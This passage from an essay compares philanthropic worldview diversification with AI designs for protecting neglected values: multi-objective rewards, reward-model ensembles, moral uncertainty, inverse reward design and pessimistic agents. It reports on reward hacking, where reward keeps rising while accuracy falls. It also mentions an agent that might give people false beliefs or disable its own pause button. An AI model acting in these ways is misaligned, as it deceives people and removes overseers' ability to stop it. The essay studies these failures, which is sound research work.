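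A person who follows common-sense morality gives up some good that only an unconventional act could achieve, and a quantilizer similarly gives up solutions that no human would have tried. These might include an unusual treatment for cancer, and finding such treatments is a large part of the reason for building a very capable system. People can recover some of this loss by arguing for reform and changing what counts as ordinary, but a quantilizer can't do so until someone gives it a better base distribution.

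## Dividing effort among several values: worldview diversification and AI with many objectives

An optimiser that stays close to ordinary conduct will neglect whatever ordinary conduct neglects. It can protect a neglected value more directly by reserving part of its effort for that value. Some large funders divide their money this way, and AI researchers have built systems that pursue several objectives or are evaluated by several judges.

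### The case for backing one worldview

A single judgement about value can reverse a funder's priorities. In 2016, Karnofsky compared one of the best charities for people with campaigns against cages on egg farms. The charity could prevent the loss of a year of human life for about $100, while the campaigns could spare more than 200 hens from confinement for each dollar. If this makes two years of each hen's life 25 per cent better, a dollar buys the equivalent of 100 years of hen life.

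Someone who values a year of a hen's life as highly as a year of a human's would conclude that the campaigns do 10,000 times as much good per dollar. If she values it a hundredth as highly, the campaigns still do 100 times as much. If she gives hens no weight, the campaigns do no good. The two causes do about the same good per dollar only if she values a hen's year at close to one ten-thousandth of a human's.

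Karnofsky thinks that, with perfect information, funders would probably find some worldviews far better guides than others. That suggests putting all their money behind their best guess. A worldview that would be 10,000 times as good as the others if correct is still about 100 times as good in expectation if funders give it a 1% chance of being correct.

Karnofsky and Coefficient Giving both deny that philanthropists should diversify for the reason investors do, which is that one bad bet could ruin them. A funder whose grants fail doesn't suffer anything like bankruptcy, and they think it should risk achieving nothing for a large enough chance of doing good. Worldview diversification, as they defend it, is therefore not a form of caution about extremes, and a funder could practise it while filling every part of the budget with long shots.

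In *On the desire to make a difference*, Greaves, MacAskill and colleagues (2022) explain how hedging against personal failure can conflict with benevolence. In one of their examples, Mustafa has $1,000 to give to two charities, one that distributes bednets against malaria and one that treats children for worms. He thinks the bednets are slightly better in expectation, but that each charity has a 50 per cent chance of doing no net good in the long run. Splitting the money cuts his risk of achieving nothing from 50 per cent to perhaps 25 per cent, but also lowers the good he can expect to do.

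In another example, Rio and Renzo each choose between a safe project and a risky one. The safe project saves two lives but does harm as bad as the loss of half a life. The risky one saves four lives or none, and if both men choose it, exactly one will succeed. If both want to be sure of making a difference themselves, they choose the safe projects, and the total benefit is equivalent to saving three lives. If both chose the risky projects instead, they would save four lives for certain.

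### Reasons to divide anyway

Karnofsky's main argument depends on diminishing returns. He guesses that in causes such as farm animal welfare, once a funder gives tens of millions of dollars a year, giving ten times as much would accomplish only about twice as much. Suppose a funder has ten equal sums of money to divide among ten worldviews, and the first sum given to a worldview does 5 units of good in the best one and 1 unit in each of the others. Giving one sum to each worldview does 9 + 5 = 14 units of good, while giving all ten to the best one does only 2 × 5 = 10.

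An equal division beats a single bet here until the best worldview is nine times as good as the others, but a division that favours the best worldview does better still. If returns decline at the same rate for sums of every size, the funder should give about 53 per cent to the best worldview and about 5 per cent to each of the others, which produces about 15.7 units in total. If the best worldview were 100 times as good, it should get almost 99 per cent. Karnofsky accepts that a difference of several orders of magnitude probably outweighs diminishing returns. He also doesn't recommend worldview diversification to someone who gives $100,000 a year.

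The two-goods example has diminishing returns built in, so dividing the resources equally yields 6.64, while spending everything on either good yields only 4.25.

Now suppose costs are constant, so x + y ≤ 10, and beauty counts double, so the true value is x + 2y. Spending everything on happiness yields 10, spending everything on beauty yields 20, and an equal split yields 15. A donor who has no idea which good counts double will average 15 whether she splits the money or picks one good. Splitting only removes the chance of getting 10 or 20. If she is 60% confident that beauty counts double, backing beauty averages 16, compared with 15 for the split. With constant costs, only someone who cares about the spread of outcomes has a reason to split, and Karnofsky and Coefficient Giving have said they don't care about it.

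Karnofsky also imagines people with different values making an agreement before they know how much money each will have. They might agree that anyone who ends up far richer should support the others' causes too. Suppose ten people each have a one-in-ten chance of receiving all ten sums, and returns diminish as before. A winner who keeps everything achieves 2 units by her own values and nothing by anyone else's, so each person can expect 0.2 units beforehand. If the winner instead divides the money equally among the ten causes, each person is sure of 1 unit, which is five times as much, though the winner achieves only half of what she could have by keeping everything.

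This argument also needs diminishing returns. With constant returns, a winner who kept everything would achieve 10 units, so each person would expect 1 unit with or without the agreement. The agreement would then appeal only to people who dislike the gamble.

Coefficient Giving divides its money mainly because it thinks worldviews may have no common scale, a reason that applies whether or not returns diminish. One person values the bonds between people who live now and help each other, while another adds up welfare across all sentient creatures over millions of years. They disagree about what kind of thing matters, so agreeing on how much a human life is worth wouldn't settle the dispute. Coefficient Giving calls this position controversial and accepts that dividing its money won't maximise impact by any single standard. The argument supports giving something to each worldview but gives little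 guidance on how much, since without a common scale nobody can show that equal shares are better than a 90/10 split.

The remaining reasons are practical. A funder that already has staff in several fields can move money quickly if its views change, and lessons from one field can help in another. Coefficient Giving adds that people who start from different assumptions can notice one another's blind spots.

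Dividing effort also helps a funder judge its own record. Suppose each long-shot programme has a one in five chance of success. The funder would learn little from one failure, because failure was likely anyway. With ten independent programmes, it would have about an 89 per cent chance of at least one success, so ten failures would suggest that its judgement was poor. Here Karnofsky does value a smaller spread of outcomes, because it helps people learn. He adds that the benefit is limited, since the same people apply similar reasoning to every programme.

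### Rules for dividing

Neither Karnofsky nor Coefficient Giving offers a formula. In 2016, Karnofsky described funding each cause until returns fell sharply, using direct cash transfers to poor people as a rough benchmark. Open Philanthropy later planned to give at least half of its available capital to *long-termist* work, which aims to improve humanity's long-run future. Philosophers and other writers have proposed more explicit rules.

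The simplest way to divide a budget among several moral theories is in proportion to one's credence in each. Another approach uses bargaining. In *The Parliamentary Approach to Moral Uncertainty* (2021), Toby Newberry and Toby Ord imagine a parliament in which each theory has delegates in proportion to a person's credence in it. The delegates debate and make deals, so those with little at stake in one decision can concede it in return for support on another.

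Hilary Greaves and Owen Cotton-Barratt use the mathematics of bargaining for a similar purpose in *A Bargaining-Theoretic Approach to Moral Uncertainty*. They draw on a solution by the mathematician John Nash. For two theories with credences p₁ and p₂, a version that gives more weight to the likelier theory picks the option that maximises

(u₁ − d₁)^p₁ × (u₂ − d₂)^p₂

where u is the option's value according to each theory and d is the value of what happens if the parties fail to agree.

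Suppose a funder has a credence of 0.8 that only happiness matters and 0.2 that only beauty matters, and that both goods are zero if the parties fail to agree. In fact both goods matter. The table shows the result of each of four rules as (happiness, beauty). The last rule ignores the credences and maximizes the smaller of the two amounts.

| Rule | Two-goods example | True value x + y | Constant costs | True value x + 2y |
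|---|---|---|---|---|
| Back the likelier theory | (4.25, 0) | 4.25 | (10, 0) | 10 |
| Divide by credence | (4, 2) | 6.00 | (8, 2) | 12 |
| Bargain | (3.85, 2.48) | 6.33 | (8, 2) | 12 |
| Raise the smaller amount | (3.32, 3.32) | 6.64 | (5, 5) | 15 |

The last rule does best here because the funder's credences are a poor guide to the true value. If happiness were the only thing that mattered, that rule would do worst in both cases.

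With constant costs, this bargain gives the same result as dividing the budget in proportion to credence. Multiplying all of a theory's values by a thousand doesn't change the bargain, so a theory can't take over the budget just because it assigns enormous importance to its concerns. Under a rule that adds up values across theories, it could. But the bargain depends heavily on what happens without an agreement. If the delegates for happiness would get their way entirely without one, they have no reason to accept anything except (10, 0).

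A funder who doesn't trust her credences could instead minimise her largest possible regret. Her regret is the gap between the good she does and the most she could have done. Suppose a pound given to cause A does between 0 and 1 units of good, and a pound given to cause B does between 0 and 3. She minimises her largest possible regret by giving a quarter of her money to A and the rest to B, which limits her regret to 0.75 units per pound, whichever cause turns out to be worthless.

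In general, if both causes might be worthless, this rule divides money in proportion to the most that each could achieve. Those upper limits are usually guesses. Someone who thinks B could do up to 1,000 units per pound would give it 99.9 per cent of the money, so a cause can still get almost the whole budget if the guess about it is high enough.

### Softmax

Jan Kulveit and Gavin Leech (2022) proposed a different rule for the effective altruism movement as a whole. They argued that people often talk as though everyone should work on the highest-ranked cause. Programmers call picking the option with the highest value *argmax*. If everybody does this, the top cause gets more people and money than it can use well, nobody looks for better causes, and small changes in the estimates lead people to make very disruptive career changes.

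*Softmax* gives every option a share that increases with its estimated value. If v is an option's value and T is a positive number called the *temperature*, its share is proportional to

e^(v/T)

With a temperature of 2, an option worth 12 gets about 73 per cent and an option worth 10 about 27. Higher temperatures make the shares more equal. Kulveit and Leech suggest starting with a high temperature to try many things, then lowering it as the movement learns. In their comparison, someone using argmax would eat at the best restaurant every night, while someone using softmax might go there about 70 per cent of the time.

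Softmax gives some protection against the optimiser's curse. The donor who compared a programme worth 11 with one speculative programme averaged 10.5 by backing whichever had the higher score. Dividing her money by softmax with a temperature of 2 raises her average to about 10.57, because she no longer gives all of it to a programme with an inflated score. Correcting the scores for their known error would give her 11, so softmax is mainly useful to someone who can't make that correction.

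The protection disappears when the estimated differences are huge. If one cause seems worth 10,000 and another 1, a temperature of 2 gives almost everything to the first. A temperature of 5,000 would leave the second with about 12 per cent, but would barely distinguish a cause worth 1 from one worth 2. An optimiser that has left something important out of its proxy can estimate large differences with just as much confidence as one that hasn't.

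Lowering the temperature as the optimiser grows more confident also removes the restraint. This makes sense if the optimiser's main problem is lack of information and its estimates improve with experience. It would be a mistake if the optimiser counted only happiness, because it would learn more about happiness from further experience but nothing about the value of beauty.

Kulveit and Leech say their analogy with the formal method is inexact. They accept that argmax does much less harm when the best options are many times better than the rest, as some global health charities are. Their case is strongest when several things must succeed together. Kulveit used the approach when planning his work on Covid, where countries did well by carrying out many different policies rather than by finding one ten times better than the others.

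### Missed trades and badly drawn worldviews

Nuño Sempere argued in *A flaw in a simple version of worldview diversification* (2023) that a funder that gives each worldview a fixed sum every year can end up doing less good than it could have by every worldview's measure. Suppose the funder's last million dollars could buy the following amounts of good, each measured by its own worldview.

| Year | Spent on health | Spent on animals |
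|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5 units | 2 units |
| 2 | 3 units | 4 units |

If the funder moves a million dollars from animals to health in the first year and moves the same amount back in the second, health gains 5 units and then loses 3, while animals lose 2 and then gain 4. Both end up 2 units better off, but fixed annual budgets for the two causes would prevent this exchange.

According to Sempere, choosing one worldview at random each time, with probabilities that match the funder's credences, has the same weakness. It can also lose the gains from splitting resources when returns diminish. In the two-goods example, if all the resources go to one good picked at random, the result is worth 4.25 whichever good is chosen.

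One reply is to allow trades between worldviews. The exchange in the table is an improvement by each worldview's own measure, so no one has to say how many hens are worth one child. Open Philanthropy also considered a rule with a similar effect, under which it would give up a modest, ordinary amount of good by one worldview's measure for an unusually large amount by another's.

Sempere regards such trades as a makeshift fix, because the rate of exchange would depend on accidents such as how well each side negotiates. He suspects that a funder would do better to estimate how much it values results in different areas and act on those estimates. He thinks the necessary research would cost less than $10 million, a small sum for a large foundation, but admits that these estimates are still rudimentary for speculative long-term work. If Coefficient Giving is right that the worldviews lack a common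 scale, more research may not produce one.

The result also depends on which worldviews the funder includes. The philosopher Richard Chappell likes worldview diversification, but argued in *EA “Worldviews” Need Rethinking* (2024) that Open Philanthropy had divided the worldviews badly. As he understood it, one worldview covered only people alive today, another added animals, and a third concerned the long-term future. He doubted that the first had a good philosophical basis, because he saw no strong reason to ignore animals or future people.

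Chappell proposed three other categories: reducing suffering, building up humanity's abilities by reliable means, and taking long shots with very large possible benefits. Health charities would belong in the second, because healthy people contribute to society in ways that spread and last. The categories would differ on how far a funder should trust explicit estimates of expected value, and on how the total value of improving human lives compares with that of preventing suffering.

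Critics replied that this would change more than Chappell supposed. One thought that a funder trying to increase humanity's abilities would favour the people likely to contribute most, and so would probably shift away from those in extreme poverty. Another said that many people value saving lives for its own sake, which none of the three categories reflects. Chappell answered that saving lives is so much cheaper in poor countries that the difference in cost probably outweighs differences in what people later contribute. He added that preventing infant deaths is a very cheap way to increase human abilities.

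The number of categories matters most when the shares are equal. If a funder divides a budget equally among three worldviews, each gets a third, but splitting one of them in two reduces the share of each of the others to a quarter. Dividing the budget by credence avoids this, provided the funder also divides the original worldview's credence between its two parts. Under either rule, a value left off the list gets nothing.

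### AI systems with several objectives

Peter Vamplew and colleagues argued in 2018 that developers might align AI systems better by treating each aspect of good behaviour as a separate objective. *Multi-objective Reinforcement Learning* (2024) applies this idea to systems that serve people with different values. Such a system gets a separate reward for each objective instead of a single number, so a designer can see what it loses on one objective to gain on another.

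Listing the objectives isn't enough to protect them, because the designer still has to choose how to trade them off. *AI Alignment Breaks at the Edge* (2026) counts a system as optimal if no other could do better on one objective without doing worse on another. Economists call the set of such results the *Pareto frontier*. In the two-goods example, the frontier includes (3.32, 3.32), but also (4.25, 0), because adding any beauty there would reduce happiness.

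Designers usually combine several objectives by giving each a weight and adding them up. *NeuroAI for AI Safety* (2024) warns that one objective then often dominates what the system learns. A tiny difference in weight can be enough when a unit of resources always produces the same amount of whichever value it goes to. If happiness has a weight of 0.51 and beauty 0.49, a system that maximises the weighted sum and has 10 units of resources will put all 10 into happiness.

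A *concave* rule avoids this by giving less credit for each further gain in the same objective. *Projection Optimization* (2025) studies a family of rules that includes the ordinary sum. For two objectives with rewards r₁ and r₂ and weights w₁ and w₂, the combined score is

(w₁r₁^p + w₂r₂^p)^(1/p)

When p is 1, this rule is the weighted sum. When p is 0.5, the system with weights of 0.51 and 0.49 chooses about (5.2, 4.8). As p falls towards minus infinity, the score comes to depend only on the smaller reward, and the system's choice approaches (5, 5). An AI designer can use this rule to impose diminishing returns on the score even where the world has none, whereas a funder has diminishing returns only if the causes do.

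A system that balances its objectives on average may still neglect one of them in each case. *AETDICE* (2026) examines systems that score each run separately and then combine the results across runs. If the scoring of a run rewards specialisation and the combination rewards balance, the system pursues one objective in some runs and the other in the rest. A hospital managed like this might alternate between weeks of short queues and weeks of good care. In another of the paper's experiments, a simulated walker collapsed when the system optimised a single measure combining two objectives, and adding a separate safety objective prevented this.

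Designers can also train a system to do as well as possible for whichever group of people it serves worst. *The Theorems of Dr. David Blackwell and Their Contributions to Artificial Intelligence* (2026) discusses one such method, MaxMin-RLHF, and connects it to a theorem about steering a list of rewards towards a target set. The theorem guarantees reaching that set under conditions that training large language models doesn't satisfy. The paper also notes that widely deployed systems don't use this approach.

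### Ensembles of reward models

An *ensemble* is a group of models whose scores a designer combines. If one reward model scores an answer too highly, others that make different mistakes probably won't. Coste and colleagues argued in 2023 that ensembles are effective at reducing reward hacking, based on experiments with artificially generated labels.

In *Helping or Herding?*, Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023) tested this with preferences from real people. They trained five language models from scratch in each of three sizes. Within each size, the models differed only in the random seed, which sets the starting values and the sample of training text. They turned each model into five reward models using different random seeds, for 25 reward models per task and size.

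The reward models had almost the same accuracy on ordinary test data, but their scores differed on answers that scored unusually well. In two of the tasks, two reward models of different origin gave their highest scores to different answers out of 16 more than half the time. So similar test results can't show that two proxies will remain similar under optimisation pressure.

Ensembles did better than single reward models, and they did better still when their members came from different original models rather than the same one. But every member shared some faults. Systems trained to write accurate summaries made them too short, those trained on the general quality of summaries made them too long, and assistants trained to be helpful overused stock formats. Eisenstein and colleagues also tried using only the lowest score in the ensemble, which worked less well than using the average, the median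 or an average with a penalty for disagreement.

*Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* (2026) proves that if a proxy is close enough to the true reward on the starting model's answers, the gains from training on the proxy carry over to the true reward. It uses this result to explain why averaging reward models helps. The explanation applies to the part of the error that differs between models and cancels out in the average.

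Afrin and Shihab (2026), in *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking*, calculate how much error is left when models share some of it. Suppose there are J judges whose errors each have variance σ², with an average correlation of ρ between pairs. The error in their average score then has variance

σ² × (1/J + ρ(J − 1)/J)

With a correlation of 0.5, five judges reduce the variance to 60 per cent of a single judge's. A hundred judges reduce it only to 50.5 per cent, which is slightly worse than the 50 per cent achieved by two independent judges.

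A designer can't detect the shared error by checking whether the judges agree. If every judge overrates long answers by the same amount, their scores look the same as they would if long answers were better. Afrin and Shihab prove that a designer can't distinguish these cases from the scores alone. Disagreement between judges reveals only the errors they don't share.

The designer therefore needs an outside measure of quality, which will also have errors. If she compares the judges with one stronger judge, the stronger judge's random errors look like errors the others all share. Afrin and Shihab suggest using two outside measures whose errors are independent, such as an exact check of the answer and a separate AI judge.

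Searching through more candidates can also increase the loss from the error the judges share. Under their assumptions, the upper limit on how far the chosen answer can fall short of the best one grows with the square root of the logarithm of the number of candidates. Going from 10 candidates to 1,000 raises this limit by about 73 per cent, however many judges there are.

*Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation* (2026) found this pattern when training a language model with a group of models judging its solutions to school maths problems. The reward rose more smoothly than with a single judge, and accuracy improved at first. After further training, the reward kept rising while accuracy fell, as had also happened with a single judge.

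The two-goods example shows why the make-up of an ensemble matters more than its size. Suppose five reward models all count only happiness, each with its own random errors. Averaging removes much of the random error, so the system chooses (4.25, 0) with greater confidence. If one of the five counts only beauty instead, the average is 0.8x + 0.2y and the system chooses (4, 2), which is worth 6.

A rule that protects against one fault can worsen another. Taking the median of these five scores would discard the only one that includes beauty and return the system to (4.25, 0). Taking the lowest would lead to (3.32, 3.32), the best result. But Eisenstein and colleagues found that taking the lowest score worked less well in practice, where their models were all meant to measure the same thing and a low score could be a mistake.

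### Many possible human goals

An AI system could also avoid committing to any short list of values. *Model-Based Soft Maximization of Suitable Metrics of Long-Term Human Power* (Heitzig and Potham, 2025) describes an agent that tries to keep people able to reach a wide range of goals, without trying to find out which goals they have.

For each person and each possible goal, the agent estimates the probability that the person would reach the goal if they tried. It then squares each person's probabilities and adds them up, which favours reliable options. Someone who can choose between two certain outcomes scores 2, while someone who can only choose between two coin tosses, with four possible outcomes in all, scores 4 × (½)² = 1.

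The agent combines people's scores with a strongly concave rule. Leaving aside an adjustment that discourages it from trading power now for power later, it divides 1 by each person's score, adds the results, and puts a minus sign in front. If two people each have a score of 2, the total is −1. If the agent takes away one person's last real choice, her score falls to 1 and she contributes −1 by herself. No increase in the other person's options can then bring the total back to −1. A simple sum of the scores would allow the trade if the other person's score rose by at least 1.

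Heitzig and Potham tested the agent on a small grid where a locked door separated a simulated person from part of the space. In all five training runs, the agent fetched the key, unlocked the door and moved out of the way without being told where the person wanted to go. The test involved one person and one obstacle, so it shows that the idea can work but not that it would be safe at scale.

They deliberately stop the agent from maximising fully, because their measure might miss a subtle aspect of power that full maximisation would then destroy. Their version of softmax depends on ratios. Each action has a cost, which is lower the more power it leaves people, and the agent chooses an action with a probability proportional to

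cost^(−β)

With β = 5, the setting used in the experiment, an action with half the cost of another is 32 times as likely to be chosen, and one with a tenth of the cost is 100,000 times as likely. The agent therefore behaves almost exactly like a maximiser when the relative differences in cost are large.

Softness can also be dangerous when worse actions far outnumber better ones. If an agent has one good action and 1,000 others that it scores as twice as bad, it picks one of the worse actions about 97 per cent of the time. Unlike a quantilizer, the agent doesn't start from a record of trusted conduct in which harmful actions are rare.

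An agent that considers many possible goals can still make the same omission in all of them, because it judges them all by the same measure of power and the same model of the world. Heitzig and Potham expect that the agent might give people false beliefs about one another if this helped them reach their goals, and that an agent that considered itself very useful might disable its own pause button.

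### How far the comparison holds

Karnofsky and Coefficient Giving divide money among worldviews because they don't want to leave good opportunities unfunded and because they doubt that anyone can rank the worldviews neutrally. Reward-model ensembles address mistaken scores, so their closest human counterpart is a second opinion, which can improve a donor's estimates without changing what she values. An AI system with several objectives and a concave rule for combining them is a much better match for worldview diversification, since both preserve values that would be lost by betting on only one.

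Both also depend on somebody having listed the important values, and on the work for one value not damaging the others. A grant for malaria nets rarely does much harm to pandemic research, so a funder can let each team pursue its own aim as hard as it likes. But if a hospital manager gives half the budget to a team that shortens queues and half to one that improves care, the first team can still make care worse by cutting the nurses' breaks. A powerful AI system is more like the hospital, because it pursues all its objectives in the same world and dividing its effort doesn't restrict the actions it takes for each one.

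The funder gives up some good by the standard of every worldview it supports. Under Karnofsky's assumptions, an equal division achieves half as much by the standard of its favourite worldview as betting everything on that worldview would. A designer who gives an AI several objectives similarly accepts a lower score on each. *UMM-RM* (2025) points out that ensembles also often take more computing power to train or run. If all the models leave out the same value, that value remains unprotected despite the extra computing power.

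## Acting while unsure what is valuable: moral uncertainty, value uncertainty and deference

An optimiser that works from a list of values protects only what is on the list. If it is unsure whether the list is right, or how much each value counts, it can take that uncertainty into account in each decision. People do this by considering what each moral theory they find plausible implies. An AI system can do it by treating its objective as evidence of what people want, and by asking them when the evidence is weak.

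### Two rules for people

The simplest rule, which philosophers call *My Favourite Theory*, is to act on whichever moral theory one finds most credible. Suppose a diner has a credence of 0.8 that eating meat is harmless and 0.2 that it is seriously wrong. Under this rule, she may order the steak.

William MacAskill, Krister Bykvist and Toby Ord argue in *Moral Uncertainty* (2020) that she should also consider how much is at stake on each theory. An option's *choiceworthiness* on a theory is how strongly that theory favours it. To find its *expected choiceworthiness*, she multiplies its choiceworthiness on each theory by her credence in that theory and adds the results. If the steak is worth 1 more than a vegetable dish on the first theory and 20 less on the second, then relative to the dish it scores

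0.8 × 1 − 0.2 × 20 = −3.2

She should order the vegetables, even though she thinks the steak is probably harmless.

Another problem with My Favourite Theory is that its result can depend on how a person counts theories. Someone with a credence of 0.4 in utilitarianism and 0.3 in each of two versions of Kant's ethics would follow utilitarianism, but if she counted the two versions as one theory, she would follow Kant. Johan Gustafsson and Olle Torpman defended the rule in 2014 by proposing that two theories count as one if the person is certain that she will never face a choice where they prescribe different acts.

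Gustafsson later found another difficulty. Suppose a philosophy course is equally likely to leave a student favouring theory A or theory B. If she comes to favour A, she will have a chance to do something that gains 1 by A's measure and loses 10 by B's. If she comes to favour B, the gain and loss will be the other way round. She takes whichever chance she gets. Before the course, her expected loss is 4.5 by each theory's measure, compared with refusing either chance.

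Some philosophers, including Elizabeth Harman and Brian Weatherson, deny that moral doubt changes what a person ought to do. If eating meat is harmless, a diner may eat it however likely she thinks it is to be harmful. They may be correct about what makes an act right, but their view doesn't help a diner who doesn't know whether eating meat is harmless.

### How much protection doubt gives

In the two-goods example, suppose the optimiser is sure that happiness matters and has a credence of p that beauty matters just as much. With the remaining credence, it holds that beauty is worth nothing. Expected choiceworthiness is then x + p·y. At the best point, moving a little of the resources from one good to the other makes no difference to this sum, which requires 2ʸ to equal p times 2ˣ. Since the two must add up to 20,

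2ˣ = 20/(1 + p) and 2ʸ = 20p/(1 + p)

The table assumes that beauty does in fact matter as much as happiness.

| Credence p that beauty matters | Happiness x | Beauty y | True value x + y |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4.25 | 0.00 | 4.25 |
| 0.05 | 4.25 | 0.00 | 4.25 |
| 0.1 | 4.18 | 0.86 | 5.05 |
| 0.2 | 4.06 | 1.74 | 5.80 |
| 0.5 | 3.74 | 2.74 | 6.47 |
| 1 | 3.32 | 3.32 | 6.64 |

A credence of 0.1 that beauty has value is enough to recover a third of what the happiness maximiser loses, and it lowers happiness by only 0.06 if beauty turns out to be worthless. Under My Favourite Theory, beauty would get nothing at any credence below one half.

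But doubt has no effect below a credence of 1/19, or about 5 per cent, because even the first unit of beauty then requires giving up happiness that seems to be worth more. Doubt also doesn't protect a value that the optimiser has never considered. If justice also mattered but was left out of the sum, it would fall to its minimum, as Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's theorem implies for any missing feature.

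Someone could reserve some credence for values she hasn't thought of. But unless she has some idea which options those values would favour, this adds the same amount to the value of every option and leaves their ranking unchanged.

### Comparing value across theories

The calculation assumes that beauty, if it matters, is worth as much per unit as happiness. For many pairs of theories, nobody knows how one theory's units of value compare with the other's. Suppose someone could save five people by killing one. Utilitarianism favours the killing by four lives, while a theory that prohibits killing opposes it but doesn't measure the wrong in lives. If she has a credence of 0.9 in utilitarianism and 0.1 in the prohibition, expected choiceworthiness favours the killing unless the wrong of killing counts for more than 36 lives, and neither theory settles whether it does.

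One reply is to find something on which the theories agree and measure everything else against it. In the two-goods table, both theories value happiness equally, so happiness can serve as the unit. But this method can produce contradictions. Suppose the optimiser thinks it equally likely that a unit of beauty is worth 10 units of happiness or a tenth of a unit. With happiness as the unit, beauty is worth 5.05 on average and the best point is about (1.73, 4.06), while with beauty as the unit, happiness is worth 5.05 on average and the best point is about (4.06, 1.73). The credences are the same in both cases and don't determine which unit to use.

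MacAskill, Bykvist and Ord think that some moral theories are comparable and others are not. For theories that assign amounts of value but have no common unit, they recommend rescaling so that every theory's values have the same variance across the options. For theories that only rank the options, they recommend a voting method that scores each option by the number of options it beats minus the number that beat it.

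Rescaling has its own drawbacks. It gives a theory on which hardly anything matters as much influence as one on which a great deal does, when both have the same credence. Adding an option can also change the result, even if nobody would choose that option. A moral parliament avoids some of these comparisons between theories by having delegates for each theory bargain instead.

### Theories with enormous stakes

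Even where theories can be compared, an unlikely one can determine the decision if it makes the stakes large enough. Philosophers call this *fanaticism*. Suppose the optimiser has a credence of 0.98 that only happiness matters, and of 0.02 that a unit of beauty is worth 1,000 units of happiness. It then maximises x + 20y, which puts all the resources into beauty and leaves no happiness. The true value is 4.25 again, at the opposite corner. A theory that forbids lying absolutely could dominate in the same way even with a credence of one in a billion.

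MacAskill, Bykvist and Ord reply that the problem also arises outside moral uncertainty. Anyone who maximises expected value faces it whenever a tiny chance of an enormous benefit outweighs a large chance of an ordinary one, so a solution to the general problem might also work for moral uncertainty. This is a reasonable defence of the theory, but it is little help to someone who has to restrain an optimiser before philosophers find that solution.

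Ignoring very small credences would help in some cases. But a theory with a credence of 1 per cent can be split into a hundred versions with 0.01 per cent each, so the result again depends on how one counts theories. Rescaling prevents the takeover, but in this example it leaves the theory that favours beauty with only about 2 per cent of the weight. That is below the 5 per cent needed to secure any beauty, so the optimiser returns to (4.25, 0).

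Someone who follows expected choiceworthiness still maximises, so it isn't a form of moderation. They have only replaced one proxy with a weighted sum of several. The sum is usually a better proxy, but an argument that some neglected cause has astronomical stakes can make maximising it lead to more extreme actions than maximising any single ordinary value would.

### Treating a stated reward as evidence

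An AI system can be uncertain whether the objective its designer wrote down captures what the designer wants. *Inverse Reward Design* (Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues, 2017) describes an engineer, Alice, who programs a robot to reach a target quickly and keep off the grass where it can. She tests it on maps with dirt and grass, and doesn't consider that it might encounter lava. A robot that takes her reward literally may drive straight through lava, because the reward includes no penalty for it.

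With inverse reward design, the robot treats the reward as a clue about what Alice wants. It assumes that designers tend to choose rewards that work well in the settings they have in mind. The probability that Alice would write a particular reward is then proportional to

e^(β × V)

where V is how much true reward the resulting behaviour earns on her test maps, and β is how reliably designers choose well. The robot uses this to work backwards from the reward she wrote to the ones she might have meant. Her maps contain no lava, so a large penalty for lava would have led to the same behaviour there as no penalty. The robot concludes that her reward provides no evidence about lava either way.

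This doubt does not help if the robot still maximises expected reward. Suppose it thinks lava is equally likely to be worth −10, 0 or +10. The average is 0, so the robot drives through the lava, as the literal robot does. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues therefore sample several rewards that Alice might have meant and have the robot judge each step by the worst of them. The lava then counts as −10, and the robot goes round it.

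Which reward is worst depends on where one measures from, as the two-goods example shows. Suppose the robot is unsure whether the true reward is happiness alone, x, or happiness plus beauty, x + y. Since beauty is never negative, x is never the higher reward, so a robot that maximises the lower one goes to (4.25, 0). If the robot instead starts from (3, 3) and counts only changes from there, x + y becomes the worse measure whenever beauty falls, while x is worse when beauty rises. The robot then raises happiness as far as it can without reducing beauty and stops at (3.58, 3), which is worth 6.58. From (2, 2), the same rule leads to (4, 2), because the robot won't give up any happiness to restore beauty that may be worthless.

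Hadfield-Menell and colleagues compared several reference points. Using the starting state made the robot tend to stay put when it was very unsure. Using its typical experience on the training maps worked best, probably because the test maps were similar. The researchers expect the right reference point to vary from case to case.

In the main tests, lava covered 5 per cent of each new map. The robots that used inverse reward design avoided it much more reliably than the literal robots, even when they had no lava sensor and had to work from 50 raw measurements of the terrain. Both kinds of robot did worse when a classifier first labelled every square as dirt, grass or target. The literal robots did worse because the classifier sometimes labelled lava as a target. The robots that used inverse reward design did worse because it was harder to infer both a reward that fitted behaviour planned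 on those labels and how uncertain to be about that reward. In another test, two sensors that had always agreed in training gave different readings for lava, and the robot headed for a target on which both agreed.

A cautious robot that avoids unfamiliar terrain will also avoid an unfamiliar pot of gold. For this reason, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues expect that asking the designer follow-up questions will be essential. The method also fails if none of the rewards the robot considers possible is close to the true one. For example, a robot that recognises terrain only by simple sums of colour values may be unable to represent what Alice wants. Neth suspects that learning people's preferences is no easier than constructing a good proxy, because under the standard axioms, knowing an agent's preferences means knowing its utility function.

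### Planning for the worst

Cohen and Hutter (2020), in *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism*, go further by making the agent uncertain about its whole picture of the world, including which events bring reward. The agent assigns probabilities to many models of the world and updates them as it learns. It selects the most probable models, enough to cover a fraction β of its belief, and chooses the plan whose worst result across those models is best. A mentor, such as a human expert, sometimes chooses for it. The agent is more likely to ask the mentor when it expects, based on its models, that the mentor would do much better than its own cautious plan.

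They prove that a sufficiently pessimistic agent will probably never be the first to cause any given event. For any event that has never happened, one possible model of the world matches reality exactly until the event happens, then predicts no reward ever again. Past experience can't count against this model, because its predictions so far have been the same as the true model's. As long as the agent still considers this model, causing the event looks worthless, so the agent either does something else or hands the decision to its mentor.

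If w is the probability that the agent initially gives to this model, the chance that it ever causes the event first is at most

(1 − β)/w

With w at one in a thousand, β must be 0.99999 to keep that chance to 1 per cent.

Expected choiceworthiness protects only values that someone has thought of, whereas this agent can avoid a catastrophe that nobody has described to it. This requires that the event be simple enough for the agent's models to represent, and that the designer trust the mentor not to cause it. The theorem does not cover a disaster that has already happened once.

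The agent avoids unprecedented good as firmly as unprecedented harm, so it would leave the first cure for a disease to its mentor. But it can do more than copy the mentor. If the mentor picks heads or tails by flipping a fair coin, and heads earns twice as much, the agent learns to pick heads more than half the time, because neither choice is new. Cohen and Hutter describe an ideal agent that nobody could run with a realistic range of models, but they hope practical approximations will keep some of its caution.

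### The off-switch game

Deference can let an agent use knowledge that neither it nor its designer has written down. In *The Off-Switch Game*, Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016) consider an agent that aims to do what is best for a person but is unsure what she wants. They ask when the agent would choose to let her stop it. The agent can act at once, switch itself off, or propose the action and wait for her decision.

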